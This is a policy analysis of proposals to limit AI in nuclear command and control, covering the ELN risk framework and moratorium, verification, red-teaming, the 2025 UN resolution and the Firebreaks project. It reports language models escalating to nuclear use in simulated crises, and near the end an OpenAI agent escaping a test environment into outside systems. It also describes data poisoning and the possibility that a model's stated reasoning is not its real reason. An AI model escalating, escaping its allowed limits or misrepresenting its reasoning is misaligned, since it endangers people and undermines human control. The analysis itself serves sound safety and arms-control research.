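A language model that suggests responses in a crisis is clearly the riskiest of the three examples, and it rates as risky on almost every measure. It is opaque and versatile, improves with scale, and can produce wrong answers that sound confident. Suggesting courses of action is a high-impact use, and the system is semi-autonomous if a leader still chooses among the suggestions.

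Even so, the framework doesn't settle whether states should forbid it. Saltini wants the moratorium to apply to the areas "with the highest integration risks", which could mean the top tier alone or the high tier as well. The scheme's practical effect depends mostly on which of these the states choose. A moratorium on the top tier would rule out autonomous retaliation, which none of the five states publicly wants. Extending it to the high tier would also rule out AI for crisis planning and targeting, which many of their specialists do want.

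A scoring system would also need a rule for combining the two kinds of risk. Suppose the states scored each from 1 to 5. A language model used in staff training might get 5 for technology and 1 for integration, while a vision model looking for launch preparations might get 3 for each. Adding the scores gives 6 for both systems, while multiplying them gives 5 for the language model and 9 for the vision model. Saltini doesn't choose a method, but multiplication fits her views better because she considers training a low-impact use.

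Lin doubts that a single score makes sense. He lists six conditions that make a use of AI less risky. Three are his practical tests for human control (time to review the output, a known truth to compare it with, and the ability to work without the AI). The others are that mistakes have small consequences, that companies already use AI for something similar, and that a separate safeguard can prevent the worst outcome. He thinks these conditions have no common unit, so policymakers should look at how many a proposed use meets. This avoids false precision, but a simple count treats all six as equally important. A system could meet five and still be unacceptable because its mistakes could start a war.

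### What the moratorium would cover and when it would end

Saltini had proposed the moratorium before the main report, in a commentary that the European Leadership Network published on 28 July 2023. The commentary opens with an imaginary war over Taiwan in 2029. An American deep-learning system that has never made a mistake reports a barrage of missiles from Chinese submarines. The operator has no time for further checks, and the United States launches a counter-attack before anyone learns that the report is false. Saltini wanted all nine nuclear-armed states to join the moratorium but thought the five nuclear-weapon states could start discussing it first.

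The wording changed over the following months, in the main report, on its web page and in a note that the European Leadership Network published about the Vienna event of March 2024:

| Statement | Models | Functions | When the pause would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Leadership Network, commentary, July 2023 | Neural networks | "Critical" NC3 systems in one passage, NC3 in general in others | Several versions, including agreed criteria for use or much better interpretability and reliability |
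| Saltini, main report, November 2023 | The most advanced deep-learning models, particularly language models and other foundation models | The areas with the highest integration risks in one passage, NC3 in general in another | When the models are "entirely interpretable" and their technological risks are solved |
| European Leadership Network, web page for the report | High-risk models | NC3 | When a comprehensive risk framework has been developed and agreed |
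| European Leadership Network, event note, March 2024 | AI | Sensitive NC3 functions | When states have developed effective frameworks |

The July wording would cover the vision model and, if routing counts as critical, the message router. The main report concentrates on foundation models, which developers train on huge datasets and then adapt to many tasks, so it could leave out a specialised vision model even if that model was high risk under the framework. Saltini assesses danger by the combination of model and use, but defines the moratorium partly by the type of model.

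The two main conditions for ending the pause are that models become entirely interpretable or that states agree on a framework. The first could make the pause permanent, since people may never be able to trace every step of a network with billions of parameters. Complete interpretability would also not be enough, because engineers can fully understand a system that is still wrong. Under the second condition, diplomats could end the pause while the models remained as opaque as before.

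An agreed framework is the more practical condition for ending the moratorium, because governments can tell when they have met it. But the condition is circular, since the states would need a framework to identify which high-risk models to pause, and the pause would end once they had agreed on one. They would need a simple temporary rule while they negotiated the framework, such as keeping all foundation models out of early warning and crisis advice.

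According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), governments still had no agreed definitions, rules or means of accountability for human control, and the nuclear-weapon states had not held sustained talks on putting it into practice. Under the framework condition, a moratorium that began in 2023 would therefore still have been in force.

### The case for a pause

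The best reason for a joint moratorium is that it could ease each state's fear of falling behind. If all the rivals hold back, each has less reason to hurry and more time to find out whether the technology works. Saltini also expects a pause to prompt international discussion of ethical standards, rules and methods of verification.

The S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore (RSIS, 2025) similarly argues that policymakers should not use language models for real decisions about nuclear warfare until researchers know more about how the models behave. It cites preliminary research in which they tended to escalate. This proposal is narrower than Saltini's because it does not cover other kinds of deep learning.

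In the July commentary, Saltini compares her proposal to the 1992 American moratorium on nuclear tests. During that pause, the United States turned to computer simulations and to experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion, which made it easier for the government to support a permanent test ban. Rule-based software could similarly give states something to use in NC3 while they wait. But other countries can't detect new software in a command centre the way they can detect a large nuclear explosion from far away.

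### Objections to the moratorium

Verification is the most serious problem. Satellites could detect Soviet silos and submarines under construction, but engineers develop AI indoors, often in civilian companies. Lin argues that even inspectors on site could not tell what a computer was doing without seeing the code it was running, and that a determined government could disguise the code's purpose. He concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

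Lin's argument is strongest for AI that helps a state find and destroy its rival's weapons, because cheating would bring a military advantage. It is weaker for a language model that gives a state's own leaders unreliable advice, because a government that adopts one endangers itself and so has a reason to hold back whatever its rivals do. Lin himself recommends self-restraint for such risks. Saltini's high-impact tier includes both targeting and crisis advice, but states might do better to separate them, since a pause on targeting would probably need inspections to survive and a pause on crisis advice could survive without them.

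Secrecy also makes assessment difficult, because scoring a model properly would require knowing its design, training data, error rates and weaknesses, which no nuclear force will reveal to a rival. Each government could still use the framework privately, but the others would have to take its word for the result. In their SIPRI report, Su and colleagues suggest starting with steps that require less disclosure. Nuclear-armed states could tell each other which attributes of AI they find destabilising without describing their own systems, and they could work out what human oversight means for each nuclear function.

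Saltini expected governments to object that a pause would make them lose an advantage over their adversaries. She replied in the European Leadership Network commentary that the pursuit of such advantages was already speeding up military AI and could lead states to deploy it too early. This explains why a pause would be useful but gives no government a reason to stop first. A better reply is that an unreliable system gives little advantage. That may persuade a government that shares her doubts about the technology, but the American memorandum of June 2026 calls for faster adoption.

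A moratorium could also block uses of AI that make accidents less likely. Marion Messmer of Chatham House argues that AI in early warning could help prevent nuclear escalation if governments understood the risks better. Outside early warning, Lin suggests that AI could help with the Pentagon's continuous checks on the reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons. It could go through information such as their conduct, finances and drug use, and flag concerns for a human reviewer. It could also help confirm the identity of people entering a nuclear site, for instance by the way they walk.

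A carefully limited moratorium could allow both of these uses. Early warning is a harder case because the same function could lead to either the benefit or the disaster. One compromise would be to run a model alongside the existing system and record its warnings without passing them to anyone in the chain of command. Engineers could then measure its false alarms against real sensor data, though they still could not learn how it would perform during an actual attack.

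### From a moratorium to thresholds

Saltini revised her approach in a paper for a European Union seminar. The paper first appeared as a chapter in *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*, a collection by Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues (2025), and she republished it through the ELN as a policy brief on 11 February 2025. The EU partly funded the paper.

The brief has a simpler account of the technology. Saltini names four limitations of advanced AI: unreliability, opacity, vulnerability to cyber-attack and misalignment. She no longer lists generalisability and scalability as separate measures of risk. She says the risk of a particular use depends on the model's attributes, its role, and the human control and backups around it.

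Two of the changes fix gaps in the earlier framework. Including backups lets her treat a message router that has an alternative path differently from one that doesn't. She also counts systems "adjacent" to NC3, such as intelligence platforms and conventional forces, because false data from them could reach nuclear decision-makers. Including these systems makes the assessment more realistic but much larger, since many military uses of AI could affect a nuclear crisis.

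She also treats the vision model more precisely now, and no longer requires it to be entirely interpretable. An opaque model that nobody verifies or backs up would be very risky in intelligence collection or early warning. But the same kind of model could be beneficial if engineers had largely dealt with false outputs and cyber-attacks and another system could do its job.

The brief calls for thresholds instead of a moratorium. The central one is that a failure of AI "should never result in catastrophic consequences". No engineer can reduce the chance of a disaster to zero, so this works better as a design rule that no AI failure should be enough to cause a catastrophe by itself. A vision model would meet this rule if its reports had no effect until independent radar data or a human analyst confirmed them. A language model that advises a president would be harder to approve, because a second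 model used to check it might make the same mistake if it was trained on similar text.

The brief does not explain why it omits the moratorium. One likely reason is that Saltini was now advising the EU, which has no nuclear weapons and so could not impose a pause, though it could pay for research. She recommends that the EU commission studies of how AI failures might lead to escalation, and use the results to set thresholds that nuclear-armed states could later agree on. Thresholds are easier to update as the technology changes than a ban on a type of model, but states remain free to adopt AI until the thresholds are set.

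### Evidence on language models since 2023

Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) supports her warning about language models in crisis decisions. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Depending on the model, they used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 per cent of their games. They never chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, in one game. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games but did so in every game with a deadline. An armed force that tested it only in exercises without deadlines could therefore misjudge how it would behave under pressure, although Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the different scenarios. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London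 defence institute RUSI, gives a less alarming account of simulated crises, in which nuclear use usually stays limited, but this offers little reassurance to a leader who wants to avoid any nuclear use.

Models were much more cautious when researchers asked them for advice one question at a time. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy and asked each question five times, with the options in random order. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of answers about escalation, and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. The most consistent model, Gemini, also recommended nuclear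 use most often. The study had no human answers for comparison, so experts might also have disagreed. The two studies' results differ partly because a long game against a hostile opponent offers many more chances to use a weapon than a single question does. Because the results differ so much, a state could not apply one reliability score to every use of a model. Neither study tested AI that classifies radar or satellite data.

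The evidence on opacity has changed less. Saltini had seen little progress in interpretability research in 2023. By 2025, Saltini considered it promising but thought that making a large model interpretable would reduce its performance somewhat. Reinhold and colleagues made a similar point about methods for explaining a model's output. This criticism is fair for models that engineers simplify to make them easier to understand, but it applies less well to methods that examine a finished network, since these need not change how it works. Newer models can also explain their choices, and those in Payne's games wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning. In one game, GPT-5.2 justified several tactical nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". A leader could read that explanation in seconds but could not reliably check whether it was the real reason for the advice.

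## Proposals for talks and openness, and what governments have done

Besides the risk assessment and the moratorium, the ELN study contains milder proposals that would leave each state free to use AI in NC3. Under these, governments would agree on terms, explain their fears and safeguards, test software together and promise not to attack certain systems. Some come from Saltini's main report and others from Oleg Shakirov's review of Russian writing:

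| Problem | Measure | Proposed in |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | A shared glossary | Russian review |
| Misunderstanding | Fear-mapping | Both |
| Mistrust | National reports on managing AI risk | Main report |
| Mistrust | Regular exchanges | Both |
| Technical failure | Shared red-teaming methods and a joint laboratory | Main report |
| Technical failure | Audit methods from other fields | Russian review |
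| Attack on NC3 | Non-interference commitments | Russian review |

### A glossary and a map of fears

The five states already have a joint glossary of nuclear terms. According to the European Leadership Network, Shakirov suggested adding a section on AI, or more broadly on the security of command and control. Suppose two governments agree to keep AI out of early warning. If one means deep learning and the other means any software that imitates human judgement, the second will expect the first to switch off rule-based programs it has used for decades. A glossary would expose that disagreement before they signed anything.

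The proposal on definitions is probably the easiest to accept, because each government would have to disclose only what it means by a word. A state might still refuse because definitions can restrict it later. If the five agreed on what "human control" requires, other countries could accuse them of falling short of it. Britain has refused to define autonomous weapons for a similar reason, and Russian diplomats have resisted discussing degrees of human involvement.

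Shakirov also thought worst-case fears had "infected" many debates on AI and nuclear weapons. In fear-mapping, states would list all their fears about AI in nuclear command, work out how each could come true, and look for ways to prevent it. Saltini also recommends fear-mapping. She suggests that the UN's disarmament office or its disarmament research institute could design and collate the reports, and she wants states without nuclear weapons to join the wider discussion.

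China, for example, might list American software that finds its mobile launchers, and the United States might list a Chinese warning system that mistakes a harmless launch for an attack. China's fear adds to the American one, so comparing the lists could show each side how its own plans increase the danger it fears.

But an enemy could also learn from a frank list where a state feels weak. If China wrote that it feared for its submarines, it would be admitting doubts about its ability to retaliate. A government might instead fill its list with complaints about weapons it wants its rivals to give up. A UN body could publish the fears without names, but with only five nuclear-weapon states contributing, readers could guess where most of them came from.

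### National reports and regular exchanges

Saltini wants the five states to explain how they manage AI risks in national reports, for example to meetings of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members. She expects this to build trust. In a useful report, a state might specify which nuclear functions exclude AI, who approves a new model and what tests it must pass. She also wants the treaty's members to hold sessions with companies and academics, who often know more about the technology than diplomats do.

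Other countries could not check such a report against classified systems. But the report would give a government's own parliament and officials a published standard to hold the government to, which a general promise of human control does not.

A state might refuse to describe its safeguards because the description would help an attacker get around them. British ministers already decline to discuss nuclear command in detail. China has a broader objection to nuclear transparency, which its representative explained in October 2025 in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), China opposed uniform standards because countries differ in the size of their nuclear forces, their policies and their security, and it wanted each country to take measures voluntarily.

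China was objecting to a different resolution, on nuclear disarmament in general, but its argument would also apply to compulsory AI reports. The argument is strongest for the number and location of weapons, because a small arsenal depends more on concealment. It is weaker for AI safeguards, since a government can say that a person must confirm every warning without revealing where its launchers are.

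Saltini and Shakirov also call for regular exchanges. Saltini wants the five states to share their methods, especially for keeping systems reliable, and Shakirov wants people who build AI to attend. Developers could make the talks more precise, for example by asking how many false alarms a year would be acceptable if diplomats agreed that a warning system must be "reliable".

For this to work, governments would have to disclose how they test systems and what kinds of failure they look for. They might refuse because those details show what they have overlooked. The engineers who know most about NC3 are the ones governments are least willing to send to meet a rival. Civilian engineers could attend more easily but could discuss the technology only in general terms.

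### Red-teaming and audits

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. A red team testing an early-warning model might alter radar tracks slightly until the model reported missiles that did not exist, or slip false examples into its training data. Saltini proposes that the five states adopt standard methods for red-teaming and create a central laboratory to test their AI applications together.

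The standard methods are much more realistic than the laboratory. A state could apply them at home and disclose only that it had done so. In a joint laboratory, it would have to give its rivals access to its models, and a rival that found a weakness could keep it secret for use in a war. Even in a discussion of methods, the team with the best attack would have a reason not to reveal it.

A laboratory might work if the states tested a practice model that none of them used, trained on public data about rocket launches. They could learn which faults are common and how to fix them, but not whether a rival's real system had the same faults, so the exercise would improve safety more than trust.

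Shakirov wanted states to learn from fields where AI audits and risk assessment are more mature. Auditors usually examine how people built and tested a system, including where the data came from and who approved each change, rather than attack the system. States could discuss such methods without disclosing anything about their own NC3. An outside audit of NC3 would require access to records and staff, which a nuclear-armed state would almost certainly refuse.

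Methods from other fields also tend to need a lot of test data. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below roughly

3 / n

A system that passes 3,000 tests without a failure probably fails less than once in 1,000 cases. But this estimate applies only to cases like those in the tests, and a warning system cannot be tested on a real nuclear attack. Red-teaming can find failures that ordinary tests miss, but it cannot show how often they would occur, because the team deliberately chooses the hardest cases.

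Shakirov also asks states to examine how AI in auxiliary systems, such as logistics, could affect critical ones. Each government could do this alone and would have good reason to. Sharing the results would be much riskier, because they would show the connections through which an attack could spread.

### Putting nuclear systems off limits to attack

In their arms control agreements, Washington and Moscow promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means", the satellites and other equipment used to check compliance. Shakirov notes that experts have considered extending this promise to cover cyber-attacks explicitly, protect non-military equipment in space and include more countries. He suggests that states discuss whether the promise could also protect AI in nuclear forces, for instance through an agreement on which targets are off limits to cyber-attack.

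Such a commitment might bar states from corrupting an early-warning model's data or disrupting a network that carries launch orders. Each side would benefit from leaving the other's warning system alone, because tampering could cause a false alarm that leads the other side to launch missiles at it.

To make the promise clear, governments would have to say which systems it covers. A detailed list would help attackers find them. A general category such as "early warning" would reveal less but might cover too many systems. The American Pathfinder tool, for example, draws on commercial as well as military sensors. If the United States claimed protection for all of them, an adversary would have to spare equipment that could also be useful in a conventional war, so it might refuse.

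A spy who wants to copy files and an attacker who wants to alter them may break into a system the same way, so a government that discovers the break-in may not know whether its rival has broken the promise. Banning all intrusions would be clearer, but no nuclear power seems likely to stop spying on its rivals' nuclear forces.

Shakirov separately asks states to study the danger that conventional weapons with AI, such as drones, pose to nuclear forces and their command systems. The cyber promise would not be enough. In Ukraine's war with Russia, it would not have covered the drones that damaged Russian warning radars and bombers, and a promise among the five nuclear-weapon states would not have bound Ukraine.

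### Official talks and expert talks

Saltini considers the US-Chinese and US-Russian relationships the most important channels for reducing these risks. For AI that the proposed moratorium would not cover, she proposes two kinds of talks. In track 1 talks, officials would discuss keeping human control of nuclear systems and the danger of relying too much on automation. In track 2 talks, experts would work out how to ensure human oversight in practice and how to test whether a system is reliable and predictable. Companies would contribute technical knowledge.

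This division makes sense because officials can commit their governments, while experts can explore an idea without anyone treating it as an offer. It also limits disclosure, since officials would have to explain only their policy, and experts without access to secret systems would have few secrets to reveal. A government might still refuse track 1 talks if it thought an agreed rule would limit its own forces more than its rival's.

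However, the two subjects are hard to keep apart. If only the experts discuss what human control requires in practice, officials may sign a promise that each government carries out differently. The experts would need a regular way to report to the officials, and Saltini does not describe one.

Track 2 talks on AI could build on an existing forum. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* mentions an annual US-Chinese expert dialogue on nuclear security, organised by the American Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Chinese Arms Control and Disarmament Association. At the Beijing meeting it describes, the association's chair spoke about the security of nuclear materials. The organisers could add AI to the agenda, although they would need to include machine learning experts alongside the nuclear security experts.

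### The UN resolution on AI in nuclear command

The broadest government action since the study is the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in NC3. Mexico began consultations on it in July, and the First Committee approved the text on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records that the full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by a similar margin.

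The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control of NC3 systems. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice and that rule out AI starting a decision to use nuclear weapons by itself. States would voluntarily tell other governments about these measures, as far as national security allows. The resolution also calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

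The request for published policies resembles Saltini's proposal for national reports, but neither the resolution nor Mexico's speech introducing it mentions the ELN. The resolution is not legally binding, as RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* points out. None of the five nuclear-weapon states voted for it:

| State | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, France | Against | The text does not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits |
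| Russia | Against | The initiative is premature, lacks agreed definitions and separates nuclear AI from wider strategic stability |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear states' reasons, according to RSIS |

The three Western states gave their reason jointly in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), where they also repeated their 2022 pledge of human control. They did not object to the principle, and they did not mention the link to disarmament when explaining this vote. The resolution does recognise one benefit of AI, that it could help verify disarmament, but RSIS takes the three governments to mean benefits for NC3 itself. India, which abstained, said openly in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) that AI could improve NC3.

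The complaint that the resolution said too little about AI's benefits is unlikely to fully explain the opposition to it, because Australia made the same complaint and still voted in favour. RSIS suggests that the nuclear states wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour. The separate votes on parts of the text give this some support. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists the United States, Britain, France and Russia as having requested votes on the resolution or its paragraphs. In the full Assembly, eight states voted against the paragraph that only put the subject on the next year's agenda.

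Some supporters also had doubts about the technical language. Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on the paragraph about AI's limitations, which lists malfunction and intrusion among the dangers. Its representative thought the paragraph confused general digital risks with those specific to AI. The criticism is fair, because an attacker can break into a rule-based warning system too.

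Russia argued that governments had no shared definition of AI or human control, so any commitment would be open to different interpretations. It also wanted nuclear-armed states to lead the discussion. Russia is right that shared definitions are missing, but that is a reason to negotiate them, and Shakirov had proposed a way to start two years earlier. Russia's preference for talks among nuclear-armed states is compatible with the ELN's proposal for regular exchanges. Russian diplomats did not offer to begin those exchanges or to negotiate definitions.

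China's position is the hardest to interpret. RSIS says China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear states, but Russia and the three Western states gave different reasons, so this does not show which reasons China shared. The resolution takes note of the 2024 statement by Xi and Biden, which may have made it awkward for China to vote against the resolution, although the United States did so.

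Mexico had softened the text to win more support. Egypt complained that the text had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states had still "elected to turn their back". Switzerland praised the changes, so they may have helped with other countries, but none of the five nuclear-weapon states voted in favour.

The Assembly also adopted a wider resolution on military AI, by 167 votes to 5. Russia and the United States opposed it, while Britain, France and China neither opposed it nor abstained. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024, but Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the country now feared a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology. The resolution only arranged three days of informal exchanges in 2026 and a summary of them, so the United States was mainly objecting to what might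 follow. Since the US administration rejected even these exchanges, it would probably not welcome a joint red-teaming laboratory.

### The NPT conference, the summits and talks between rivals

The Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference of April and May 2026 was an obvious place for the national reports Saltini had recommended. The United States used its report to renew its promise to keep a human in the loop, but Saltini had wanted states to also explain how they manage the risks.

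Saltini had hoped to build on the previous review conference, in 2022. Its draft final document contained a paragraph on dialogue about new technologies, but the members never adopted it. The 2026 conference does not seem to have produced that dialogue either, since the Arms Control Association still found no sustained talks four months later.

Saltini also suggested discussing the moratorium at the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in Seoul. There, in September 2024, 60 of the 100 countries attending adopted the non-binding *Blueprint for Action*, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). The blueprint's promise of human control closely follows the wording of the 2022 Western pledge, so the pledge is a more likely source for it than the ELN study.

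At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, the United States joined China in declining to support the declaration. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that the Chinese delegation promoted its own idea of "human-centered" military AI there. The summits have let many governments state a common principle, but a declaration without the two leading AI powers can do little to reduce the mistrust between them.

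Talks between the rivals have produced one clear result, the statement by Biden and Xi in November 2024. In April 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called on all parties to seek consensus on military AI through dialogue. That November, however, the American representative told the First Committee that China and Russia had not engaged in meaningful arms control. A year later, the United States, China and Russia were reportedly discussing limits on AI in their nuclear arsenals. They had published no agreement by the end of November 2026, and the reports do not link the talks to the ELN's proposals.

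### The Firebreaks project

The ELN has continued its work on the subject through Firebreaks, a project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a private foundation, funds the project. The partners argue that earlier recommendations for reducing the risks of AI in nuclear operations were "tentative and scattershot". They accept that a human in the loop is necessary but do not think it can prevent every kind of accident.

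The partners plan to start by having specialists in AI policy and nuclear operations draw up a list of specific measures. They will then use tabletop exercises and other feedback to judge whether the measures suit the United States. Finally, they will ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the same measures could work there. The ELN's main task is to help with this last step by finding those experts through its European network.

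Firebreaks starts with the United States alone, whereas the 2023 study looked for common ground among five countries. This should make precise proposals easier, because the United States could adopt a measure without waiting for its rivals to agree. But a measure designed for the American system may not suit a smaller or more secretive nuclear force. According to the project page, which cites a report on new technologies that called for "fail-safe" reviews of nuclear weapons, the work will expand on earlier ELN material. The page does not mention Saltini's study, though the two projects overlap.

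The European Leadership Network's 2026 commentary *Beyond the Rome Declaration* gives an idea of what a firebreak could be. It discusses an incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and got into outside computer systems. The commentary accepts that this does not show that a language model could break into nuclear command. But it concludes that governments should use several layers of barriers to keep AI tools away from data and functions they are not authorized to use, rather than rely on assurances about how a model will behave.

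An AI tool that schedules maintenance for missile crews, for example, could run on a network with no connection to the one that carries launch orders. Engineers could check that separation without understanding how the model reasons, and the government would not have to show the model to a rival. Separation would not help with a tool that interprets warnings, because its output has to reach the people who decide.
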